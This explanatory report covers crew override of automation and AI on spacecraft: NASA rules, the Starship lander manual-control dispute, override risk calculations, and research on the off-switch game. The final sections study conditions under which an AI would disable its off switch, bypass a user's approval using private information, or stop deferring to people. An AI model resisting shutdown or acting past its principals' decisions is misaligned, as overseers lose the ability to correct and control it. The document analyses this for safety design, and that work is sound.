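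Other software keeps the agent to its role. One component checks every request against the agent's permissions and the ship's current limits. Another keeps the official record of the evidence, and a third ranks the possible causes. The agent cannot change the ranking, approve its own requests or declare the problem solved. These checks resemble run-time assurance, but they mostly test whether the agent has permission and the conditions for an action are met, whereas a run-time monitor calculates the state a command would leave the ship in.

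The researchers built a prototype and tested it in an imaginary emergency on a flight to Mars, modelled on a false ammonia alarm on the space station in 2015. Speaking through a small tabletop robot, the agent told the crew about a possible leak, confirmed that they were isolated from the affected module, and asked whether they had noticed any irritation or haze. The system blocked the crew from going back in to look, so the agent sent a mobile robot, which drove itself to a mock-up of the suspect equipment, took a photograph and returned a simulated reading of no ammonia. The ranking of possible causes then shifted towards a faulty instrument. After a person approved, conventional software reset the mock instrument, and a separate reading showed no ammonia.

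The whole sequence worked in the one run that Lopez-Francos and colleagues report, which is evidence that the parts fit together and that the crew's approval can act as a real barrier. They did not measure whether the agent made diagnoses more accurate or helped people decide better, and they left tests with missing, late or conflicting evidence for future work.

The agent could also steer the crew towards approving the wrong reset despite the barrier, because it chooses which evidence to seek and explains that evidence to them. The design reduces this risk by keeping the original photographs and the crew's exact words, which people can check for themselves if they have time.

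### When the station's Russian computers failed

All these designs need some computer to keep working. On June 13, 2007, the International Space Station lost all six computers that controlled its Russian section: three central computers and three terminal computers that passed commands to equipment. The shuttle Atlantis, which had brought a new set of solar arrays, was docked at the time.

The most serious loss was the Russian thrusters. The station's gyroscopes could still hold it steady, but once they reached their limit, they needed the thrusters to reset them. Willsey and Bailey explain in *Space Vehicle Powerdown Philosophies Derived from the Space Shuttle Program* that Atlantis could turn the station with its own thrusters but was due to leave within a week. Its departure would jolt the station, which might then be unable to steady itself. If that happened, power and communications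 would become unreliable, and it would be dangerous for any ship to dock or leave, including the Soyuz that served as the crew's lifeboat.

The atmosphere control system also stopped, according to James Oberg's *Space Station* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station* reported that the Zvezda module warmed up without its cooling system. But the crew was in no immediate danger of suffocating. *NASA Eyes Workarounds for Space Station Computer Glitch* reported that the station had enough oxygen for ten people for 56 days when Atlantis launched.

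Keeping the shuttle at the station gave more time, but the shuttle made its electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, so its oxygen supply limited how long it could stay. Flight controllers started from a procedure they had written before the mission, checked each step with the relevant specialists, and had the crew switch off equipment that wasn't needed immediately. This added a day. A second round of cuts, together with oxygen from the station, made another day possible. Meanwhile, managers seriously considered having the station's crew leave before the shuttle did.

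On June 15 two cosmonauts used cables to bypass what looked like a faulty power switch, and four of the six computers restarted. NASA (2007) reported that the other two were running by the next day. So the outage lasted about three days, with experts in several countries working on it and a second ship alongside.

The cause emerged weeks later. According to internal NASA documents reported by IEEE Spectrum, moisture had corroded a connector and short-circuited a wire that carried a "power off" command. Designers had added the command to protect the computers from power surges, but a single line ran to all three redundant units, so corrosion in one place could turn them all off. The bypass cables blocked the false command but also removed the surge protection.

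If one wire or signal could stop both the AI and its backup, the AI's shutdown switch might become the most likely way to lose the ship. The switch should act on the AI alone, and the backup should have its own power supply and wiring.

### How a handover can go wrong

Changing controllers is risky because for a moment both of them, or neither, may be commanding the ship. NASA considered both cases for the Shuttle. If one signal failed at a main computer, that computer would keep commanding its share of the flight controls while the backup sent its own commands. If a different signal failed at the backup, the main computers would halt and the backup could not send anything, so the crew would lose control.

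The designers therefore set different thresholds for the main and backup computers. A main computer halted only if it received all three signals that the crew had pressed the button, so a stray signal could not stop it. The backup took over if it received any two, because the main computers were probably halting by then. The circuits proved very reliable. By 1994 engineers had confirmed only two failures, both early in the programme.

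A backup also needs to track the ship's position. The Shuttle's backup followed the same sensor data as the main computers. If it lost track of them, it had to extrapolate from its last good information. Flight rules barred the crew from engaging it after it had extrapolated for 10 seconds during the powered climb, or 45 seconds during re-entry. Erminger and O'Roark call these figures rough estimates and note that even 10 seconds might be too long if the Shuttle was turning. A backup that received all its data through the AI would be worse off, because it could not detect bad data.

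The first commands after a handover can also do damage. If the new controller has the wrong position for an engine or a wing flap, it may move the part violently. The Shuttle's backup therefore read the state of the equipment before sending commands, according to Humphrey and Price.

Some faults in a backup stay hidden until it takes control. The Shuttle's backup did not use its transmitters for flight commands until the crew engaged it, so a broken transmitter would have gone unnoticed until then. Orion's backup is easier to check because it issues commands all the time. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it did so throughout re-entry without ever being in control. Even so, one of Hirsh and Gupta's lessons is that people may forget the backup when they change the main software. That danger would be greater with an AI that its developers update often.

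NASA requires that crews be able to override automation manually, but only where switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. When people take over from the AI, they also have to know exactly which functions they now control, and they may have to switch between manual and automatic control more than once, as Starliner's crew did.

Giving control back needs as much care. When a Shuttle crew restarted one of the main computers, they were not to touch anything else for 10 seconds before and after the switch. Otherwise the computer might fail to synchronise with the others, either then or at the next phase of the flight.

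## The rule that crews must be able to override, and the Starship dispute

NASA requires manual override for human-rating, its process for certifying that a space system is safe enough to carry people. The rules cover every flight on which NASA makes the mission decisions and is responsible for the crew's safety, even when a company owns the ship. In March 2026 NASA's auditors revealed that the agency and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company's lunar lander would comply.

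### What the rules require

Requirement 4.4.2 of NASA's technical standard for human-rating, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), says the crew must be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation", such as an automatic abort or a change of mode. This applies only when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the ship that could have the same result.

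Under requirement 4.5.1, the crew must be able to control the ship's flight path and attitude by hand. The requirement does not apply during the climb through Earth's atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), if engineers have determined that stress and heat leave no benefit in manual control. The rocket has to keep to such a narrow path there that a pilot could only follow the guidance software. The requirement also does not apply when there is nothing to steer with, such as when a capsule is hanging from its parachutes.

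NASA justifies the steering rule by saying that control of the flight path is "a fundamental element of crew survival". It justifies the more general rule by saying that software at the highest level is too critical for each programme to decide for itself whether it needs an override.

The difference in wording matters because a design could escape 4.4.2 by being too hard for people to operate. If nobody could fly a ship by hand, changing to manual control would be catastrophic, and 4.4.2 would no longer apply. Requirement 4.5.1 prevents this for steering, but an AI that ran the air or power supply could still escape 4.4.2 this way.

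The standard also sets a minimum level of control. The crew must be able to bypass the guidance software, which chooses the path, and give orders directly to the flight control system, which carries them out. They must be able to fly any path the system is capable of. Software may still translate the pilot's movements into thruster firings, as it does on Orion, but NASA does not accept a design that limits the crew to options chosen by the guidance software. An AI that let its crew choose only from three landing sites it had selected would not meet the standard.

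The controls must also be easy to use. Test pilots grade an aircraft's handling from 1 (best) to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale, and NASA requires a grade of 3 or better when the ship's flight controls are working properly. The crew need displays, instruments or windows that show what the ship is doing, and engineers have to test these in a cockpit.

Several other requirements in the standard would affect a controlling AI.

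| Requirement | What NASA requires | What it would mean for a controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.3 and 4.3.4 | One accidental action by a person must not cause a catastrophe, even after a system has failed | Knocking the AI's off switch must not endanger the crew |
| 4.3.5 | People or other systems can limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously | The ship needs a way to contain the AI even if the AI has passed every test |
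| 4.4.1 | The crew can monitor and control any system where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort | The crew would often need their own controls for air and power |
| 4.4.3 | People elsewhere can do the same remotely, under the same conditions | Mission control could restrict the AI while the crew were away from the ship |
| 4.6.1 | A crew can at least order an approaching uncrewed ship to hold, continue or break away | One crew could stop another ship's AI from coming closer without shutting it down |
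| 4.7.1.3 | During launch, the ship aborts automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically | Some actions have to stay automatic because people are too slow |

NASA includes 4.3.5 because it is very hard to prove that complex software will never do anything dangerous. The rule on approaching ships is less useful to a fleet because it covers only uncrewed ships. Between two crewed ships, the standard requires a direct voice link, so one crew would have to ask the other to restrain its AI.

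### How the rules developed

NASA had written safety requirements for crewed flight by January 1969, six months before the first Moon landing. The current wording on overrides comes from a later set of procedural requirements, NPR 8705.2. NASA policy keeps technical requirements out of procedural documents, so in December 2023 the agency moved the wording unchanged into the new standard. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003; Bayt, 2024) separately covers ships that travel beyond Earth orbit.

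The rules may soon change. While preparing the standard, NASA accepted many comments from its experts but left them for a future revision. That revision is meant to fit the rules to NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars and its partnerships with companies. The standard has no separate requirements for AI, and a revision would be an obvious place to add some.

### Who can grant an exception

A programme that cannot meet a requirement needs a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet it. Several people share the decision on whether to grant one. The programme manager is responsible for getting the ship built and flown, and so has a reason to want the waiver. The technical authorities are NASA experts who oversee the programme independently of its managers, with separate funding and authority that comes ultimately from the Administrator.

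If a ship has no spare or backup to control a potentially catastrophic hazard, the standard requires the agreement of the technical authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center in Houston, who accepts the risk to the crew. A waiver of the manual control requirement would probably need the same agreement, since the crew would again bear the risk. The NASA Administrator then decides whether to certify the ship. Certification allows the programme manager to operate it, within set limits, on the missions NASA has defined.

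A programme can also avoid asking for a waiver by arguing that its design already complies. Under 4.4.2, the programme and the technical authorities decide what form the override should take and record it in the ship's certification plan. If they accept a very limited override, nobody has to request or explain an exception. For an AI, how they define an override could therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

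All this happens before launch. A commander who distrusts the AI during a landing cannot obtain a control that the designers left out.

### The dispute over SpaceX's lander

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship rocket to carry astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface and back. It will stand 171 feet (52 metres) tall after landing, with the crew near the top. On March 10, 2026, NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of the project (IG-26-004). The audit found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the lander met "the intent" of the manual control requirement, as Tribou reported in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*.

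The disagreement was getting harder to resolve. NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The auditors wanted a solution before the lander's critical design review, which determines whether a design is stable enough to be finalized and manufactured. Without one, they warned, the review "may lock in automation as the only available landing method", or NASA might have to demand late changes that would delay the lander. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to request a waiver to stay on schedule. The crew might then be unable to intervene if the automation failed, which the auditors thought could cause the loss of the crew or the mission.

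NASA has limited influence over the design because it is buying a landing service and SpaceX owns the lander. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece critical of Starship, estimates that NASA is paying less than a fifth of the rocket's development costs. Turner (2026) argues in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that this type of contract lets NASA track progress well but gives it little leverage in a technical dispute over human-rating.

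That underrates the agency's power to refuse to certify the lander, since no NASA crew can fly in it without certification. But refusing would leave NASA without that lander until SpaceX changed the design, and NASA wants astronauts on the Moon in 2028. Anyone who buys an AI-controlled ship as a service would face the same problem, so the contract should define the crew's controls before the company designs them.

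### Why the Crew Dragon waiver may not carry over

NASA has already granted SpaceX one exception, a waiver from the manual control requirement for Crew Dragon. Tribou reported in March 2026 that Dragon has since made all its dockings with the station autonomously.

SpaceX and NASA had also disagreed over Dragon's controls, with SpaceX at first wanting only touchscreens with a few flight commands and NASA wanting something like the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. Garrett Reisman, a former NASA astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let crews fly manually from the touchscreens, according to a news report quoted in The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a blog post. Dragon's crews therefore had some manual control despite the waiver, which presumably applies to phases of flight or kinds of control that the touchscreens do not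 cover.

The auditors doubt that the waiver is a good precedent for the lander. Before Dragon carried anyone, SpaceX had flown the cargo version to the same station for years. Starship will not have a comparable record in the environment where its crews will depend on it. NASA requires an uncrewed Moon landing first, but the test ship does not have to include the life support system, airlock or elevator, so it will weigh less than the one that carries astronauts.

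This reasoning would count heavily against a new AI. Dragon received its waiver because its software had already done much the same job, but developers might retrain an AI between flights. NASA would then have to decide how much of the old version's record still applied to the new one.

### The case for landing automatically

SpaceX does not appear to have published its case for relying on automation. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) noted that both NASA and its lander companies had said little about their work. SpaceX's earlier position on Dragon suggests that it sees little need for traditional manual controls, and its flight record gives that view some support.

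On November 14, 2026, a Starship returned from 14 orbits of the Earth, slowed, turned upright and descended to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. Greenwood (2026) described the flight in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. The day before, the booster's engines had stopped too soon during its return. Its guidance system calculated that the booster was in the wrong position for a catch and diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico.

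Both events show that automation can fly Starship precisely and respond to some failures. They are weaker evidence about landing on the Moon, where the lander will have to find safe ground without a tower to catch it. Ditching the booster was also a good decision only because nobody was aboard.

Another argument for automation is that manual control helps only crews who have practised it. According to The Space Review, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office warned in 2025 that Starship's delays could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on the lander's controls. If that happened, taking over might be more dangerous than leaving the software in control. But NASA and SpaceX could address the lack of training with simulators, and training would be pointless if the ship had no manual controls.

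SpaceX could also point to NASA's estimates of risk. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that the agency will tolerate about a 1-in-40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations on the first two landings. New Space Economy's summary of the audit says Starship meets that limit on current estimates. However, the standard treats such estimates as only part of the evidence for safety, because they rest on uncertain assumptions. A ship that meets the limit must still meet the separate requirement for manual control.

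The crew has reason to want that control because the terrain is hazardous. The region around the Moon's south pole has slopes of up to 20 degrees and rocks up to 65 feet (20 metres) across, while NASA wants the landers to tilt no more than 8 degrees. Two uncrewed landers built by Intuitive Machines tipped over after touching down on the Moon. A pilot might have seen a better spot, but both landers were far smaller than Starship, and their failures provide little evidence about its software.

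Moon Monday's *What is pending for SpaceX Starship to be a Moonship* reported that NASA was considering moving the first landing nearer the equator, to easier ground. That would make automation safer, but it would not help if the software itself went wrong.

### Apollo, Soyuz and China's lander

Astronauts used manual control in all six Apollo landings, a record the Inspector General cited in support of the requirement. In the last part of the descent, the commander tilted the craft with a hand controller to move it over the surface, while the computer still kept it steady and helped manage the engine. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong used manual control to fly past a field of boulders.

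Apollo's record is strong evidence that a crew can land this way, but weaker evidence that a modern crew would need to. The Apollo computer could measure height and speed by radar but had no sensors for detecting rocks and craters, so a person had to look for them. According to New Space Economy, NASA has been helping both its current lander companies with hazard detection and the design of manual controls. If the new sensors work, pilots will have fewer reasons to take over, but they would still need to if the sensors failed or an AI misread their data.

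For part of its flight, Russia's Soyuz capsule has a backup other than a human pilot. If it loses its main attitude control while returning to Earth, it can switch to a ballistic entry, a steeper path that needs much less control. NASA's standard cites this as an example of a dissimilar backup. A ballistic entry saved the Expedition 6 crew in 2003, but they landed short of the target and were left in a survival situation because rescuers didn't know exactly where they were. Engineers then added a location system, which worked when another Soyuz made a ballistic entry after Expedition 15.

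A Moon lander cannot rely on air and parachutes. Its nearest equivalent is to abandon the landing and climb back to orbit, which NASA requires landers to be able to do without help from Earth. An abort button could therefore protect a crew who distrusted the AI, as long as the engines still worked and the button did not depend on the AI. It would not satisfy 4.5.1, because the crew could not choose their own path. They would also have to give up the landing even if the AI's only fault was its choice of site.

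China has kept a manual landing option for its crewed lunar lander, Lanyue. According to Moon Monday, Chinese astronauts have been training in a simulator with controls for overriding the automatic touchdown, and engineers are using their feedback to improve the lander. This is evidence that a modern lander can offer both manual and automatic landing. Lanyue has not yet carried a crew, so no one knows how well the arrangement works in flight.

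### What NASA has done since the audit

The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. The recommendation does not require NASA to refuse another waiver or to guarantee that Starship's crew will be able to land manually.

Blue Origin, which is building a competing lander called Blue Moon, had not made its main decisions about manual control when the audit appeared. That could be an advantage, because a design is cheapest to change before it is built. The company and NASA have since set up a full-size model of the crew cabin where astronauts can test the layout and suggest changes. NASA plans to use whichever lander is ready, so it could favour the one with better manual controls, or accept worse ones because that lander was finished first.

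Pressure to meet the 2028 date may encourage NASA to waive the override rule. Moon Monday quotes a report that NASA is prepared to help its contractors with measures "from embedding subject matter experts to relaxing requirements". NASA has already dropped the requirement that the landers use a particular lunar orbit, which changed the route. Waiving the override rule, however, would remove a way for the crew to save themselves.

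The disagreement was still open in May 2026, when NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* described it again. By then, SpaceX's critical design review, the point by which the auditors wanted an answer, had slipped to August. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement or a waiver since. Creech's October presentation, *NASA’S Human Landing System*, listed "crew-in-the-loop testing" among SpaceX's activities. This means that people are taking part in tests, but not necessarily that they are practising landing by hand.

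Artemis III, planned for 2027, will give astronauts experience with one or both landers in Earth orbit. NASA's *Artemis III* (2026), a podcast with the agency's lander engineers, describes the mission as a test of docking with early versions of the landers, so it cannot test a landing. If Starship has manual landing controls, the first person to try them on the Moon will be an astronaut on board, unless someone on Earth steers the lander during the uncrewed Moon flight.

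## Calculating when an override makes the crew safer

A manual override can save a crew from a faulty AI, but it also lets them interrupt an AI that was about to do the right thing. Whether it makes them safer depends on how often the AI is faulty, how often the crew wrongly interrupts it, and how often each mistake is fatal. The probabilities in the examples below are invented unless the text names a source, because nobody can yet measure them for an AI that controls a fleet.

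### The override inequality

Take one flight, or one dangerous part of it such as a landing. Five probabilities matter:

- *p*: the AI makes an error that will destroy the ship unless someone intervenes
- *s*: a person notices the error and intervenes in time
- *r*: the intervention saves the ship
- *f*: a person intervenes when the AI is right
- *h*: the mistaken intervention destroys the ship

Without an override, the chance of losing the ship is *p*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *sr*) + (1 − *p*)*fh*. The override therefore makes the crew safer when

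*p* · *s* · *r* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *h*.

The left side is the chance that the override saves a ship the AI would have destroyed, and the right side is the chance that the override destroys a ship the AI would have kept safe.

Suppose that *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.6, *f* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.05. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 1 in 600. If the AI makes a fatal error on 1 flight in 100, the override saves about 300 ships in 100,000 flights and destroys about 50. With a fatal error on only 1 flight in 10,000, the override saves only 3 ships and still destroys about 50.

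The break-even point moves a long way when one of the other numbers changes.

| Change to the example | The override helps if the AI's fatal error rate is above about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 600 |
| People catch only a tenth of fatal errors (*s* = 0.1) | 1 in 120 |
| People intervene wrongly five times as often (*f* = 0.05) | 1 in 120 |
| Half of all mistaken interventions are fatal (*h* = 0.5) | 1 in 60 |
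| A mistaken intervention is almost always harmless (*h* = 0.001) | 1 in 30,000 |

The last row shows why a limited override can be worth having even with a very reliable AI. A crew that presses a lunar lander's abort button by mistake will lose the landing but probably not their lives. Full manual control of a landing has a higher *h*, so it takes a better pilot or a worse AI to justify it. The dispute over the Starship lander is partly about these quantities, since manual controls are worth more if the software is likely to fail and the pilot could then land the ship.

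An operator who wanted to remove the override would have to know that *p* was low enough. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 600, engineers would need about 1,800 flights without a fatal error, far more than all the crewed spaceflights in history. They could add simulated flights, but these would test only the dangers that somebody had thought to simulate.

Doubt about *p* favours keeping the override. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the AI makes a fatal error on only 1 flight in 10,000, but see a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would destroy the ship on 3 flights in 10. The average chance of a fatal error is then about 1 in 320. The override is worth having at that rate, though not at the engineers' best guess of 1 in 10,000.

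### How NASA weighs launch aborts

NASA has made a similar calculation for the Space Launch System, the rocket that launches the Orion crew capsule. If the rocket fails, the capsule can break away and bring its crew back to Earth. Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson describe in *Application of Fault Management Theory* how NASA chose the abort triggers, which are the checks that detect a failure dangerous to the crew. For each trigger, analysts estimated the chance that it would save the crew, then subtracted the chance that a false alarm would start an unnecessary abort and kill the crew.

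The real figures are not public, but Lo and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If 10% of launches failed to reach orbit, and each failure would kill the crew without an abort, the abort system would have to save the crew in nine out of ten failures to reduce the crew's risk of death to 1%.

The chance that an abort works changes during the climb. An explosion low in the atmosphere generally throws out more debris, which is more likely to hit the escaping capsule. Higher up, the capsule can often survive even if it is caught in the blast. A crew's chance of saving a ship from its AI would also vary during the flight, so a single value of *r* for a whole mission could be misleading.

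An extra trigger is useful only for failures that the other triggers would miss or detect too late. Similarly, a human override adds less safety on a ship with other protection. Suppose an AI would make a fatal error on 1 flight in 200, but run-time assurance stops nine out of ten of those errors. Only 1 flight in 2,000 would then need a human rescue, which is below the break-even point of 1 in 600.

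The rocket can recommend an abort but cannot start one. Orion's computers act on that recommendation immediately, without waiting for a person. If the danger is less urgent, the rocket sends a warning and the crew choose the best moment to abort. The flight director can also order the crew to abort.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a general rule for deciding whether a human or an automated system should detect failures. It combines how likely each is to miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how bad each mistake would be, and how likely a failure is. If failures are very rare, false alarms matter a lot because almost every flight is an opportunity for one.

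### When software should overrule the crew

The same reasoning can justify letting software overrule a person. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) analyses two situations: a driver fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, and a driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver or intervene by applying the brakes or resisting the steering.

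A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects the driver's mistake, and the driver responds. Automatic action requires only the first two. Suppose the computer makes each judgement correctly 95% of the time and drivers respond to 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 63% of accidents, and automatic action about 90%.

But the computer will sometimes act when there is no danger. An unnecessary warning is annoying, but unnecessary emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that whether people should always have final authority depends on the context.

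Automatic protection in a car can be hard, meaning the driver cannot overrule it, or soft, meaning it only stiffens the steering wheel. In driving simulator experiments, people readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to let the computer block a lane change. The computer in those experiments made no mistakes, so drivers might be even less willing to accept a real system that sometimes does.

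Soft protection, such as a prompt to confirm the override, would suit a crew with time to spare when taking control from an AI. If the prompt halved the rate of mistaken interventions and reduced *s* only from 0.5 to 0.45, the break-even point in the first example would move from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 1,100, so the override would be worth having even with a more reliable AI. In the last seconds before docking, however, the delay for confirmation might reduce *s* almost to zero.

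### Shutting down the AI after an alarm

An alarm that the AI is faulty changes the calculation because it gives the crew new evidence about this flight. Suppose the AI is faulty on 1% of flights. The alarm goes off on 95% of those flights, but also on 5% of flights where the AI is working properly.

Of 10,000 flights, 100 have a faulty AI, and the alarm goes off on 95 of those. It also goes off on 495 of the 9,900 flights with a sound AI. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so when the alarm goes off, there is about a 16% chance that the AI is faulty.

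That result depends heavily on the share of AIs assumed to be faulty before the alarm. If 5% were faulty, perhaps because developers had just made a large update, the same alarm would mean a 50% chance of a fault. If only 1 in 1,000 were faulty, the chance would be less than 2%.

A 16% chance of a fault may still be enough to justify a shutdown. Suppose the chance of losing the ship during the rest of the flight is 0.2 with a faulty AI, 0.001 with a sound one, and 0.02 on the backup. If *q* is the chance that the AI is faulty, keeping it gives a risk of

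0.2*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*).

Shutting it down gives a risk of 0.02, whatever *q* is. The two are equal when

*q* = (0.02 − 0.001) / (0.2 − 0.001) ≈ 0.095.

The crew should therefore shut down the AI if the chance of a fault is above about 9.5%. At 16%, the risk of losing the ship is 3.3% with the AI running and 2% on the backup, so shutting the AI down is safer even though it probably has no fault.

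If the backup were worse, with a risk of 5%, the threshold would rise to about 25%, and the crew should keep the AI despite the alarm. In this example, switching to any backup with a risk above 3.3% is more dangerous than keeping the suspect AI. That risk has to include the danger of the handover itself, so it may be much higher during an engine burn than in quiet flight.

The crew may also be able to restrict the AI. Suppose limiting it to giving advice makes the risk 3% if the AI is faulty and 1% if it is sound. With the original 2% backup, the best choice depends on how likely the fault is.

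| Chance that the AI is faulty | Risk if they keep it | Risk if they restrict it | Risk if they shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before any alarm) | **0.3%** | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 16% (after one alarm) | 3.3% | **1.3%** | 2.0% |
| 78% (after two independent alarms) | 15.7% | 2.6% | **2.0%** |

The last row assumes a second alarm that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the second alarm stayed silent instead, the chance of a fault would fall back to 1%. Two alarms that used the same sensor could both be wrong for the same reason, so the second would add little evidence.

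A second check can be worth waiting for. If the crew could not restrict the AI, shutting it down after the first alarm would carry a 2% risk. Waiting for the second check, and shutting down the AI only if that check also raised an alarm, would carry a risk of about 0.6%, plus the danger during the wait. The crew should wait if a faulty AI would have less than about a 9% chance of destroying the ship before the second result arrived.

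### The off-switch game

So far the AI has no influence over its own shutdown. A more capable AI might predict a shutdown and try to prevent it, since it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to work out when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The AI in the game tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that human wants. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

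Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with zero for switching off. Let π(*U*) be the chance that the human allows an action of value *U*, and let E stand for the average over everything the AI considers possible. The AI's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A perfectly competent human allows every good action and stops every bad one. Waiting for that human's decision gives the AI all the benefits of acting and none of the harm, so Δ is never negative. It is positive if the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad. An AI that aims for what is best for the human therefore has no reason to resist the switch.

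Suppose a ship's AI proposes an early engine burn that would save fuel but spoil a scientific observation. It estimates an 80% chance that the crew would welcome the burn, making it worth 10, and a 20% chance that they care more about the observation, making it worth −30. Acting immediately has an average value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for a commander who always chooses correctly has an average value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, a gain of 6.

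Now suppose the commander chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whichever answer is correct. The value of waiting becomes

0.8 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30*e* = 8 − 14*e*.

If the commander errs 10% of the time, the AI still gains 4.6 by waiting. The gain disappears at an error rate of about 43%, and above that rate waiting is worse than acting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses this kind of two-outcome game, reducing the problem to whether the action is good and whether the human chooses rationally.

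The more confident the AI is, the less it gains by waiting for the commander. If it were 99% sure that the crew would welcome the burn, waiting would no longer help once the commander's error rate passed about 3%. If it were completely certain, it would wait only for a human who never made a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a more realistic kind of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the AI's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

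Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second term is what the AI would lose if somebody overruled it at random.

Their example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear and the child understands little about driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. A confused or unconscious astronaut could pose a similar problem for an AI.

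Making the AI as uncertain as possible would leave it too hesitant to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a balance between an AI too certain to accept correction and one that asks too often. But the AI does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI without any will disable its off switch if the human's rationality is limited.

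### Objections to the game, and replies

One objection is that even a small chance of misunderstanding people can remove the AI's reason to wait. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. By the AI's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking immediately has an average value of 40, and asking first averages 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. But if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher average value.

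A supporter of the game could reply that an AI that already knows what she wants is right not to ask. Neth accepts this when the AI's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to protect people from an AI whose designers had described their wishes badly, and giving the AI good initial beliefs may be just as hard as describing those wishes well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's related objection that an AI with the wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction.

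An AI may also avoid shutdown because it knows things that people do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI obtains code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

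| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average value of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses the user when the code is old, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same result.

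A possible remedy is to share the information. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always leave the decision to a rational human who knows everything it knows, or to whom it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some cases, giving the human more, but not all, of the information or allowing only limited communication makes the AI ask less often. On a ship, an AI might have thousands of sensor readings and the commander might have only a minute to read them, so full communication would often be impossible.

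The game also leaves out any harm from waiting. In the engine burn example, an AI that was 99% sure would gain only 0.3 by waiting for a perfect commander, so acting would be better if the delay lowered the payoff by more than that. Engineers could reduce this problem by having the AI ask before the burn becomes urgent.

Critics at MIRI, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised a more fundamental objection to the work of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original game. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the dispute. An AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to observe them and learn. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, as the LessWrong page on *updated deference* explains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit: an AI with another source of information might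 disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

On a crewed ship, people keep getting new information, such as a strange smell or a message from Earth, so an AI should rarely be able to conclude that it has nothing left to learn from them. This answers the objection only if the AI recognises how much information it lacks, because an overconfident AI could still stop listening too early.

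Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a related reason to doubt that an AI would resist shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, particularly if people explain how serious the danger is, so an AI that would normally prefer to keep running might prefer to stop once asked. This depends on the AI caring about the harm and believing the person, and a crew could not take either for granted in a faulty AI.

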